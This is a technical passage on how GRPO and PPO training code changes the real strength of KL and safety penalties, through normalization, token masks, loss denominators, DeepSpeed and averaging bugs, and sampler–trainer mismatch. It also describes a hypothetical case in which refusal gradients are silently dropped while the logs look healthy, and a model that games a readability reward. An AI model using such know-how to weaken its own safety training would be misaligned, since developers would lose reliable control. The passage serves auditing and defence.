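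The last row of the table shows a limit on how weak the penalty can get. When the policy answers a prompt correctly 99% of the time, all 16 responses are right in 85% of that prompt's groups, and in those groups the penalty pulls the policy back with no opposing push from the reward. Averaged over all groups, the effective coefficient is 0.27β, compared with 0.10β from the large-group formula. With 0/1 rewards and groups of G responses, this average cannot fall below β/√(G − 1).

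Continuous rewards have no such floor. If a reward model scores 16 nearly identical responses with a standard deviation of 0.01, the effective coefficient is 0.01β. Those small differences may be mostly noise, and *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's normalized gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The KL penalty is therefore weakest on the prompts where the reward is least informative.

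Moving the penalty into the reward causes a different problem when every response in a group earns the same task reward. Only the penalty then varies, and GRPO divides it by the penalty's standard deviation, so β cancels out. A coefficient of 0.001 has the same effect on that prompt as a coefficient of 1. This may have contributed to the collapses that Yao and colleagues saw when they put the penalty in the reward under standard GRPO. *ARES* (2025) also shows that putting the penalty in the reward makes the advantages noisier.

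### Difficulty bias and the case for normalizing

Dividing by σ also changes how much each question counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a "question-level difficulty bias", because questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong receive extra weight. They point out that reinforcement learning code usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which treats all questions alike. Their algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes the division.

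Even with the extra weight, extreme questions have less influence than evenly split ones. For 0/1 rewards, the push toward right answers is proportional to p(1 − p) without normalization (Dr. GRPO) and to √(p(1 − p)) with it (GRPO). In Dr. GRPO, a question with 8 right answers out of 16 has 4.3 times the influence of one with a single right answer. In GRPO, it has 2.1 times the influence. Whether the extra weight is a bias depends on whether the developers meant to maximize average accuracy, as written in the formula, or to give hard questions more attention.

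In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance and made wrong answers much shorter. But it also removes GRPO's division by response length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the division by the standard deviation. The paper sets β to zero throughout, on the grounds that a rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, stays accurate when the policy drifts. Its experiments therefore don't show how normalization affects a KL constraint.

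In Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, the reward term without the division matches the usual RLHF objective except for a factor of 1 − 1/G, because the mean that the code subtracts includes each response's own reward. The effective coefficient becomes βG/(G − 1), or 1.07β for groups of 16 and 2β for groups of two. The increase is the same for every prompt, so a team can easily correct for it.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division by the standard deviation, on the grounds that a question's reward variance indicates how sharply its gradient changes, so the division adapts the step size to each question. On two sets of mathematics problems, normalization helped most in the middle of training, especially on harder questions. Noise could reduce the benefit early in training, and later the advantage stopped growing.

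For a single prompt with fixed rewards and no KL penalty, dividing by σ acts as an adaptive step size, which changes how fast training goes but not where it ends up. When the loss includes the penalty, the division also changes the balance between reward and penalty, and therefore the optimum. The optimum can also move when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for diverse answers and found that normalization changed the final probability of the best answer by up to 0.19.

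A compromise is to divide by one running standard deviation for all questions. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images, and the difference in results from GRPO's scaling was within the variation between random seeds. The paper used no KL term. If the loss included one, every prompt with varied rewards would have the same effective KL coefficient, and a team could set β to offset the scale. This seems the better default for anyone who states a KL constraint, unless per-prompt normalization clearly improves results on their task.

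### A safety penalty among several rewards

Developers often add a safety penalty to other rewards and normalize the sum. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are right and earn 1, the other 8 earn 0, and one of the right responses breaks a safety rule and loses λ. GRPO then assigns these advantages:

| Stated penalty λ | Violating response | Right, no violation | Wrong, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.88 | +1.13 | −0.88 |
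| 10 | −3.79 | +0.48 | +0.05 |
| 100 | −3.87 | +0.28 | +0.24 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 barely changes the violating response's advantage, since no advantage in a group of 16 can be below −√15, or about −3.87. The larger penalty mainly shrinks the difference between the advantages of right and wrong answers almost to zero, and it gives the wrong ones a positive advantage. If all 16 responses had the same task reward, the violating response's advantage would be about −3.87 for any positive λ.

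Within this group, the code divides the penalty and the task reward by the same number, so they keep their stated ratio, but this doesn't hold across the batch. A group with 8 right answers and no violation has a σ of 0.5, so the code doubles its task reward. With λ = 10, the violating group has a σ of 2.34, so the penalty's weight falls to 4.3. The ratio of the penalty to the other group's task reward is therefore 2.1 to 1 instead of the stated 10 to 1, and it is still about 2.1 to 1 with λ = 100.

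Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, studied this problem in training that adjusts the weights automatically, raising a penalty's weight while violations exceed a limit. They found that normalizing the sum changes a weight λ to λσ_C/σ_S when each component is measured in units of its own standard deviation. Here σ_C is the standard deviation of the violations and σ_S is that of the sum. Changing one weight changes σ_S and therefore the strength of every other component.

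The penalty was stronger than its weight implied in one of their experiments and weaker in another. In a grid world where an agent was allowed to step on lava in at most 1% of cases, normalizing the sum cut violations almost to zero even though the learned weights were small. In a driving simulation, the weight for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but compliance reached only 88.7% on ordinary scenes, against a target of 99%. Normalizing each component before adding them raised compliance to 92.8%.

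Components with different spreads cause a separate problem. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that if two rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of their sum. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. They trained a Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In one example, the model got a readability score of 0.99 by answering in simple English. GRPO lowered the accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. Removing the division by σ, as Dr. GRPO does, leaves the correlations the same, and Dr. GRPO also lost accuracy in this test. Normalizing each reward separately raised the accuracy score to 0.66.

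### GDPO and attempts to repeat its gains

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of normalized sums. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) produce the same advantages, so a response that meets both goals gets no more advantage than one that meets a single goal. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, the method that gives the paper its name, normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results with chosen weights, and normalizes again over the batch.

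In their first experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and correct format, and averaged the results over five runs. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO was ahead by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. GRPO without the division by σ reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format, so simply deleting the normalization is risky.

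They also trained three models to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit 0.2% of the time when trained with GDPO and 2.1% of the time when trained with GRPO. Enforcing the limit lowered accuracy under both methods, from 55.4% before training to 53.1% with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO.

Even with GDPO, the stated weights remained an unreliable guide to the length reward's real strength. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the rate of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, smaller weights loosened the limit steadily.

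Evidence from other groups is mixed. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that GDPO beat GRPO at training an image generator on two rewards. Girgis and colleagues used GDPO as a baseline on grade-school mathematics, where it reached 62.9%, 77.0% and 76.8% accuracy on three model sizes. Summing the rewards with automatically adjusted weights gave 64.0%, 75.1% and 73.1%. Normalizing each reward separately and also adjusting the weights beat both, at 71.2%, 80.2% and 88.7%.

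Verma reports the clearest failure of separate normalization. Four versions, tried on a search agent with five rewards, all did worse than a single reward that counted good behavior only when the answer was correct. Verma attributes this to the five rewards rising and falling together, so that normalizing them separately produced conflicting updates. Verma describes the method as a variant distinct from NVIDIA's GDPO, so this is not a strict replication. One version crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory, and the book lists some results as not measured.

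Separate normalization also creates two problems for anyone enforcing a penalty. First, if a programmer tries to make a violation count ten times as much by returning −10 instead of −1 from the reward function, the normalization removes the factor of ten. The weight has to multiply the normalized value instead.

When the KL penalty is in the loss, GDPO's final batch normalization can weaken it relative to the reward. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, with a single reward, this step multiplies GRPO's advantages by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number with any variation in reward. If only 64 of 512 groups vary, the factor is 2.8. For a prompt with one right answer in 16, the effective KL coefficient then falls from 0.24β under GRPO to 0.09β. As the policy masters more prompts, M falls and the penalty weakens further on the rest.

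Other designs avoid normalizing the penalty by its own spread. *ORPG* (2026) centers the helpfulness and safety rewards separately but divides both by a common scale, which preserves their ratio. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training caregiver agents, gives every violating conversation a fixed negative advantage, so a high score elsewhere cannot compensate for the violation.

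### Logging the effective coefficient

When the KL penalty is in the loss, the program can measure the effective coefficient from the numbers that reach the optimizer. For each prompt, it fits a straight line to the group's advantages as a function of their raw rewards. The slope is the change in advantage per unit of raw reward after all the scaling, and the effective coefficient is β divided by the slope. With one right answer in 16, the slope is 4.13, so β = 0.04 gives an effective coefficient of 0.0097. Points that fall off the line indicate clipping.

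If the reward includes the penalty, the fit needs the penalty as a second variable. The effective coefficient is then the absolute value of the penalty's slope divided by the reward's slope. With running reward scaling, it is enough to log the current scale at every update and record whether the code applies it before or after subtracting the penalty.

The log should show the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles across prompts, since an average hides the prompts with the weakest constraint. Groups with identical rewards have no slope and need a separate count. Verma lists the standard deviation of the rewards among the first things to check when the variety of a policy's output collapses, but averaging it over a batch mixes groups whose rewards don't vary with groups whose rewards vary a lot.

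Using the measured slope also avoids a mismatch between definitions of the standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun divide the sum of squared deviations by G, so two responses with different rewards get advantages of ±1. The GDPO paper's examples give ±0.71, which implies division by G − 1. The choice changes the effective coefficient by 41% in groups of two but only 3% in groups of 16.

For combined rewards, the log should record each component's raw mean, its standard deviation, and its weight before and after normalization. Girgis and colleagues plot the stated and effective weights side by side, and in their grid world the plot showed that the goal and the lava penalty had at one point swapped places in importance. The same chart should include the raw violation rate, because a normalized penalty averages zero in every group no matter how often the policy breaks the rule.

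## Masks and averages: which tokens the constraint covers

Even when β has its intended strength, the penalty depends on which tokens the mask includes in the sum and on the denominator used for the average. Papers rarely specify the mask, and the denominator in the code sometimes differs from the one in the paper.

Suppose a response has 20 tokens with a KL divergence of 0.05 nats each, and the code adds 80 padding tokens to match the longest response in the batch. If the code sets the KL at padding positions to zero but averages over all 100 positions, the result is 0.01 nats per token instead of 0.05. The average also changes with the batch: if the longest response had 1,000 tokens, it would be 0.001. A controller that adjusts β to hold this average at a target would allow five times the intended divergence in the first case and fifty times in the second.

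Setting the padding to zero at least keeps the sum correct. Without a mask, the padding adds arbitrary log ratios, which can make the total negative.

### Prompts, endings and tool output

The stated KL divergence averages over text the policy wrote, not over the prompt. If the mask includes the prompt, the code also measures how differently the two models predict the user's words. A long prompt on which they nearly agree lowers the average and hides drift in the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that in direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, the usual rule is that prompt tokens provide context but neither they nor the padding receive a gradient.

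The end-of-text token belongs in the sum because stopping is one of the policy's actions. Suppose that at some point the reference model would stop with 5% probability and the policy stops with 95% probability. That token's log ratio is 2.94 nats. If the other 19 tokens contribute 0.05 nats each, the response's total is 3.89 nats, three quarters of it from the last token. A mask that ends one position early reduces the total to 0.95 nats and leaves the policy's increased tendency to stop early unpenalized.

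This mistake is easy to make when padding and end-of-text share one token, as is common in models without a separate padding token. If the code masks out every copy of that token, it also drops the real end-of-text token, so neither the reward nor the penalty acts on the decision to stop. Keeping every copy treats 80 filler tokens as the policy's output. The mask has to be based on position instead. It should include every token through the first end-of-text token, as verl's response mask does, or the whole response if it reached the length limit without one.

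Agents are models that call tools such as a search engine or a browser, so their transcripts also contain text that the tools return. Verma gives a mask of 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and a mask of 0 to tool results, retrieved pages, and user and system messages. A model trained to predict tool results learns to invent them instead of calling the tool, while its loss falls smoothly. According to Verma, the signs of this fault in reinforcement learning are that scores on held-out tasks drop and the model starts reciting retrieved text.

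Counting tool output also distorts a KL constraint. Tool output usually makes up most of an agent's transcript. If nine in ten tokens come from tools and the policy and the reference model agree on them, a divergence of 0.05 nats per policy token is logged as 0.005. When the penalty is in the loss, it also keeps the policy's predictions of tool output, such as web pages, close to the reference model's, which the stated constraint does not require.

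### A mask of all zeros

Verma documents a bug that can make the mask cover no tokens during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. TRL's `assistant_only_loss=True` setting should restrict the loss to the assistant's text. To find that text, TRL looks for markers in the model's chat template, the file that formats a conversation for the model. The template for Qwen3.5 has no such markers, so TRL either stops with an error or returns a mask of all zeros and continues, depending on the version. Users proposed adding the markers, but the Qwen team declined because it considers masking the training library's job, so each user has to make the short edit to the template.

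If every mask in a run is empty and the masked loss is the only term, the loss is always zero and has no gradient, because it is a sum over no tokens. Verma says the loss curve can still look plausible while the model learns nothing, but that would require another loss term, or a mask that is empty for only some examples. In either case, Verma is right that the program should check the mask itself and not trust the name of the setting.

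An empty mask on a KL penalty would be easier to misread, because code that guards against division by zero would log a divergence of exactly zero, which looks like perfect compliance. A policy moves away from its reference model as it learns, so an exact zero after the first few updates almost certainly means that the code is not measuring the divergence.

Verma recommends checking that the mask has the same length as the token array, contains at least one 1, and has zeros on tool results and ones on tool calls. Someone should also print one transcript with its mask overlaid, which takes about thirty seconds and can reveal a mask shifted by one position. Such a mask would pass the checks on length and count.

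### What the code divides by

*ARLArena* (2026), a study of stable training for agents, describes four ways of combining token losses. The two most common are to average over all tokens in the batch and to average within each response and then across responses. Another option is to divide by a constant, such as the maximum response length. The table compares these three for a batch with one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, using a constant of 4,000 tokens per response.

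| Denominator | Weight of a token in the short response | Weight of a token in the long response | Short response's share | Long response's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens in the batch | 1/1,100 | 1/1,100 | 9% | 91% |
| Each response's own length | 1/200 | 1/2,000 | 50% | 50% |
| A constant | 1/8,000 | 1/8,000 | 9% | 91% |

The batch average and the constant give the same shares here, but under the batch average a token's weight varies from one batch to the next. If both responses had 4,000 tokens, that weight would fall from 1/1,100 to 1/8,000, while the weight under the constant would not change.

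The stated objective subtracts β times the divergence of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens, so each token carries the same weight however long the response is. Dividing the sum by a constant preserves this and changes only the size of the updates, but dividing by the response's length gives each token less weight in longer responses. With β = 0.04, the penalty on each token has a weight of 0.0004 in a 100-token response and 0.00001 in a 4,000-token response.

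Whether this weakens the constraint relative to the reward depends on whether the penalty is inside the same average as the reward. *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a GRPO objective with the reward term and the KL term inside one average. Any denominator then applies to both, so β still sets the balance between them at each token. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) prints the KL term outside the average that covers the reward term. The formula doesn't show whether this KL term is the divergence of the whole response or an average per token. In the first case, the penalty on a 1,000-token response is 1,000 times stronger relative to the reward than in *CLIFF*'s formula. In the second, the two formulas agree.

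When the penalty is part of the reward, averaging it over tokens shrinks it without shrinking the rest of the reward. Suppose a 1,000-token response diverges by 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.1. The stated penalty is 0.1 × 50 = 5 units of reward. Code that subtracts β times the *mean* per-token divergence subtracts only 0.005 units, and the shortfall grows with the length of the response.

Length also matters when a negative advantage penalizes breaking a rule. If the code divides this penalty by response length, each token in a 4,000-token violation receives one fortieth as much penalty as each token in a 100-token violation. The policy can then learn to write longer responses when it breaks the rule.

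### Five libraries that divided by response length

Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, describe the same effect for right and wrong answers and call it a response-level length bias. The policy comes to favor brevity in right answers, because short ones get larger updates, and length in wrong answers, because long ones get weaker corrections.

GRPO's published formula includes the division by response length, so its code matches its statement. PPO's objective, as Liu and colleagues write it, is a plain sum over tokens, but they found that all five open-source implementations of PPO for language models they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) normalized the loss by response length. This mismatch appeared in open-source code before GRPO was published.

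They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the code packs text into fixed-length sequences, so dividing by the length means dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same line of code changes the objective. Replacing the token count in the denominator with a constant, such as the generation limit, fixes this.

The mismatch also affects how to read earlier results. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO and saw responses grow longer during training, which researchers often took as a sign of developing reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that the loss code may have caused part of the growth, an explanation that anyone checking only the PPO formula would have ruled out.

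### Which denominator is best

Later papers differ on the best replacement. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to find many objects in an image. Early in training, shorter responses were more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed the model toward listing fewer objects. The paper divides by a constant instead. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and extended reasoning, and averages over all tokens. Averaging within each response would have weakened learning in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.

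*EviRover* (2026) argues against averaging over all tokens for agents, because a few very long transcripts can dominate an update. For example, if seven transcripts have 500 tokens each and one has 10,000, the long one gets 74% of the weight, and the effective sample size is about 1.8 transcripts instead of eight. The average can also upset the balance between positive and negative advantages, which GRPO centers at zero in each group. If a right answer has 100 tokens and a wrong one has 1,000, the wrong one gets 91% of the weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither method is satisfactory, because averaging over all tokens ties a response's influence to its length and the other method ignores length.

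Verma blames length bias on averaging across the whole batch, recommends averaging within each response, and says Dr. GRPO was built to remove the same bias. This reverses Liu and colleagues' analysis, because Dr. GRPO removes the division by response length that Verma recommends. Verma's explanation, that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly over many tokens, also describes the effect of averaging within each response. The change may still have helped in Verma's runs by reducing the total influence of long answers. A report that a team "fixed the length bias" could refer to either of two opposite changes, so an auditor has to read the line of code that does the division.

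For a stated KL constraint on whole responses, a constant denominator is the natural choice because only a constant gives every token the same weight in every batch. A team can use a different denominator for the reward, but the effective KL coefficient then varies with response length. For example, if the reward term is divided by a constant 4,000 and the KL term by the response's own length, the effective coefficient is 40β for a 100-token answer and β for a 4,000-token one.

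### How much the denominator changes

The measured effects on test scores are often small. Mu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only its wrong answers or only its right ones. This should make the bias especially visible, because all the updates then push toward longer answers or all push toward shorter ones. They repeated both runs with Liu and colleagues' correction. On two sets of competition problems, each scored with a generous and a tight length limit, no score changed by more than 1.8 points. Seven of the eight scores fell slightly, and the correction did not change how the two kinds of training compared.

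The effect can be larger with GSPO, which clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly cancel. GSPO with a raised upper clip limit discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the bias toward shorter responses dominates. They trained a vision-language model with each algorithm, changing only the loss. Its responses grew longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO.

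Their remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length. Compared with GSPO, it raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition by up to 2.9% for one text model and 6.9% for another. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made responses grow longer under GSPO too, so the loss was not the only influence on length.

Verma describes nearly the same multiplication as a bug in TRL. When TRL computes one probability ratio per response, its loss array has one number for each response. Under the loss settings `dapo` and `bnpo`, the code multiplies that number by a mask with one entry per token, and the array software stretches it to fit without warning. This multiplies each response's advantage by the response's token count. LUSPO introduces the same weighting on purpose, apart from an overall scale. Verma recommends the setting `grpo`, which avoids the multiplication and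 so restores the length bias that LUSPO corrects.

Since a wrong denominator can leave test scores almost unchanged, good scores are weak evidence that a penalty has its stated weight.

### An average of averages

A training batch is often too large for a GPU's memory, so the program splits it into *micro-batches*, computes the gradient of each, and adds the gradients together before updating the model. This is called gradient accumulation, and it should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

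*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) describes two errors at this step in widely used software for supervised fine-tuning. In the first, the program averages the loss within each micro-batch and then averages those averages, which gives every micro-batch equal weight however many tokens it contains. The same happens when several GPUs each compute a local average.

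Suppose the same error affects a KL term, and one micro-batch has 100 tokens with a divergence of 0.01 nats each while another has 900 tokens with 0.05 nats each. The correct average is 46/1,000 = 0.046 nats, but averaging the two micro-batch averages gives 0.03. Each token in the longer micro-batch gets 56% of its proper weight and each token in the shorter one gets five times as much as it should, so the penalty is weaker than stated on the text that has drifted further.

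The error can also change which denominator a program uses. If each micro-batch contains one response, an average over "all tokens" becomes an average within each response, even if the configuration file specifies otherwise. A constant denominator avoids the problem, and so does averaging within each response, as long as every micro-batch has the same number of responses.

Blog posts from Unsloth and Hugging Face had described the error in October 2024. verl's developers fixed it in November 2025, but OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, another fine-tuning library, still had it when Limozin and colleagues wrote in April 2026. Their fix adds up the losses and the token counts separately across all GPUs, then divides once. The code then multiplies the result by the number of GPUs, because the distributed optimizer will divide by that number when it averages the gradients.

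### Keeping only the first micro-batch

The second error was more damaging. DeepSpeed, a library for training large models on many GPUs, can save GPU memory by running the optimizer on the CPU. In September 2024, a code change put the line that copies gradients to the CPU inside a branch that ran only for the first micro-batch. The GPU still accumulated the later gradients correctly, but they never reached the optimizer. With eight micro-batches, seven eighths of the batch had no effect on the update.

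The bug affected any library, including TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory, that used this DeepSpeed option with either of two memory-saving modes. DeepSpeed's developers have accepted a fix that moves the copying line out of the branch.

Limozin and colleagues measured both errors by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Each figure below is the average over six benchmarks and three training runs, with the standard deviation across runs.

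| Software | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both errors | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl, a separate implementation | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The optimizer bug clearly accounts for most of the gap. The evidence that the averaging error lowered scores is weaker, because gains of 0.8 and 0.6 points are close to the variation between runs. Its effect was clearer in the training log, where it made the loss fluctuate more. Compared with a correct run, the optimizer bug shifted the average loss and made the gradients look much too small, but someone watching only the faulty run would have had no reason to expect larger values.

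The table below combines these findings with those of Liu and colleagues on PPO.

| Library | PPO loss divided by response length | Average of averages in fine-tuning | Exposed to the DeepSpeed bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| OpenRLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| verl | Yes | Until November 2025 | No |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
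| LLaMA-Factory | Not reported | Yes | Yes |

### The published comparisons

The errors affected more than one model because other researchers had used the faulty software for their baselines. Several papers proposed *mixed-policy* methods, which combine imitation and reinforcement learning in one stage, and reported that these beat the usual approach of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The new methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, while some of the fine-tuned baselines came from the affected libraries. The optimizer bug therefore lowered the scores of those baselines but not of the new methods.

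With both errors fixed, the usual sequence averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed-policy method, SRFT. Corrected fine-tuning alone scored 52.2, above the published averages of 50.1 for LUFFY and 51.8 for Prefix-RFT. With Llama-3.1-8B, the usual sequence scored 43.7 on a smaller set of benchmarks, compared with 21.5 for the best mixed-policy method, HPT.

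The case is stronger against some papers than others. LUFFY used the affected software, and Prefix-RFT copied LUFFY's baselines. For ReLIFT and HPT, Limozin and colleagues infer the problem, because neither paper gives its full fine-tuning settings. SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason, a learning rate ten times lower than the others used. SRFT still had the best average on three tests outside mathematics. Mixed-policy training might help if it started from a properly fine-tuned model, which none of these papers tried.

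### What this implies for a safety term

Limozin and colleagues studied capability, measuring test scores after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. They did not test a KL penalty or any other safety term. Their results show that a basic fault in shared training code can survive for more than a year and distort several papers, but they do not show that such a fault has ever weakened a safety constraint.

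A safety term in the loss would still pass through the same code. If the program shuffles its data and computes the reward and the penalty together on each example, the DeepSpeed bug discards both in the same proportion. The updates become noisier, but the balance between the two terms stays about the same on average.

The result is very different if the safety examples have their own micro-batch. Suppose a batch has seven micro-batches of ordinary tasks followed by one of harmful requests that the model should refuse. Under the DeepSpeed bug, no gradient from the refusals would reach the optimizer. The log would still show a safety loss at every step, because the program computes the loss before the bug drops the gradients. That loss might even fall if training on the ordinary tasks made refusals more likely.

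The averaging error could instead make the safety term too strong. Refusals are often short, so a micro-batch of 20-token refusals would count as much as one of 2,000-token answers, giving each refusal token 100 times the weight of a token in the longer answers. If a team tuned its safety weight with this error in place, a library update that fixed the averaging would make the term much weaker, even though the team's configuration had not changed.

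Limozin and colleagues found the errors by comparing separate implementations, which takes a lot of work. It takes less work to process one fixed batch whole and then again in eight micro-batches of unequal length, with random features such as dropout turned off, and compare the gradients that reach the optimizer. These should agree up to rounding error. Either bug would make them differ, if the check reads the gradients on the CPU side, after the copy.

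## When the sampling engine and the training engine disagree

A trainer can process every token of a batch correctly and still misapply the constraint, because the formula averages over text sampled from the policy. In large runs, developers generate that text with a separate inference engine optimized for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, because generation needs one pass through the model per token. A training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, then scores each finished response in a single pass and computes the gradient. Both engines load the same weights, but they give the same tokens slightly different probabilities. Below, μ is the sampling engine's distribution and π is the training engine's.

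Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described this mismatch as a hidden form of off-policy training, in which a policy learns from text that another policy generated. When they ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in vLLM and FSDP, they found that vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave the same tokens a probability of 0.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The sampling and training engines use different kernels, the routines that do the arithmetic on a GPU, which add numbers in different orders. The number format determines how coarse the rounding is. In BF16, the usual format, the next number above 1 is 1.0078, while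 in FP16 it is 1.00098.

The order of additions also depends on how many requests the engine is handling at once. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Kernels that give the same result at every batch size prevent this variation, but *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that results can still change with the number of GPUs that share a layer's work.

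Mixture-of-experts models amplify rounding errors. In each layer, a router sends the token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny difference can change which experts it picks when their scores are nearly equal. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two engines on about 20 million tokens. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015 nats per token, compared with 0.0006 for a model without experts.

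Mismatched settings can produce much larger gaps. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the sampler draws at temperature 0.7 while the trainer scores at temperature 1. The sampler then picks the first token 95.8% of the time, and KL(μ‖π) is 0.024 nats per token. This gap may not appear in the log. Yao and colleagues found that vLLM's engine could not directly return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from.

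Agent software can also alter the tokens. If it stores a transcript as text, the trainer must convert the text back into tokens, and "unhappy" may come back as one token when the policy sampled "un" and "happy". The trainer then scores a token that the policy never sampled. *T1* (2026) and *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describe training systems for agents and large models, avoid this by keeping the sampled token IDs.

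In asynchronous training, the sampler's weights are also out of date. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this cause from the numerical ones by scoring each token a third time, in the training engine but with the sampler's old weights:

$$\log\pi-\log\mu=\underbrace{(\log\pi-\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}})}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{(\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}-\log\mu)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}.$$

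They trained small Qwen3 models for 40 steps. With an 8-bit sampler, the numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 nats per token. When the sampler kept its initial weights, the policy lag grew roughly a hundredfold.

### What the KL estimate, the ratio and the clip refer to

When the training engine computes both log π and log π_ref on the sampler's text, the average of k1 is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

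The logged value is therefore the sampler's distance from the reference model minus its distance from the trainer. If the sampler is 11 nats from the reference and 1 nat from the trainer, the logged value is 10, and a run with a limit of 10 continues.

A mismatch of 1 nat is realistic, because a gap of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. The two engines' probabilities for a whole response then typically differ by a factor of about e, or 2.7. The gaps on individual tokens can be positive or negative, but they don't cancel out, because the average of log μ − log π over the sampler's own text is KL(μ‖π), which can't be negative. At the 0.0015 nats per token that Ma and colleagues measured, the longest response they allowed in training, 30,720 tokens, would accumulate about 47 nats, a factor of more than 10²⁰.

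Users normally get the model through an inference engine, so a limit meant to protect them should apply to the inference policy, μ. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that the inference policy's reward is the real objective. A program can estimate KL(μ‖π_ref) by using the sampler's recorded log probabilities in place of log π. The deployed model may run in a different number format again, so the specification should name the engine to which the limit applies.

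The mismatch also affects the probability ratio, whose denominator should come from the sampler. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.25 before any update. Some code recomputes the denominator in the training engine, so the ratio is 1 and the mismatch neither affects the clip nor shows up in the log. Other code uses the sampler's value, so the ratio starts at 0.5. If the advantage is negative, the clip then removes that token's gradient because of a rounding error.

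When the sampler's weights are stale, the choice of denominator can leave the clip useless. Li and colleagues measured how far each run ended from ordinary on-policy training, in multiples of the distance between two independent on-policy runs. PPO, which centers its clip on the trainer's policy just before each batch, ended 699 times that distance away, compared with 534 times without a clip. Their method, which centers the clip on the sampler's old weights, ended 1.9 times that distance away. The difference between PPO and their method overstates the effect of the denominator, because their method also corrects the gradient for numerical error and can refresh the sampler's weights.

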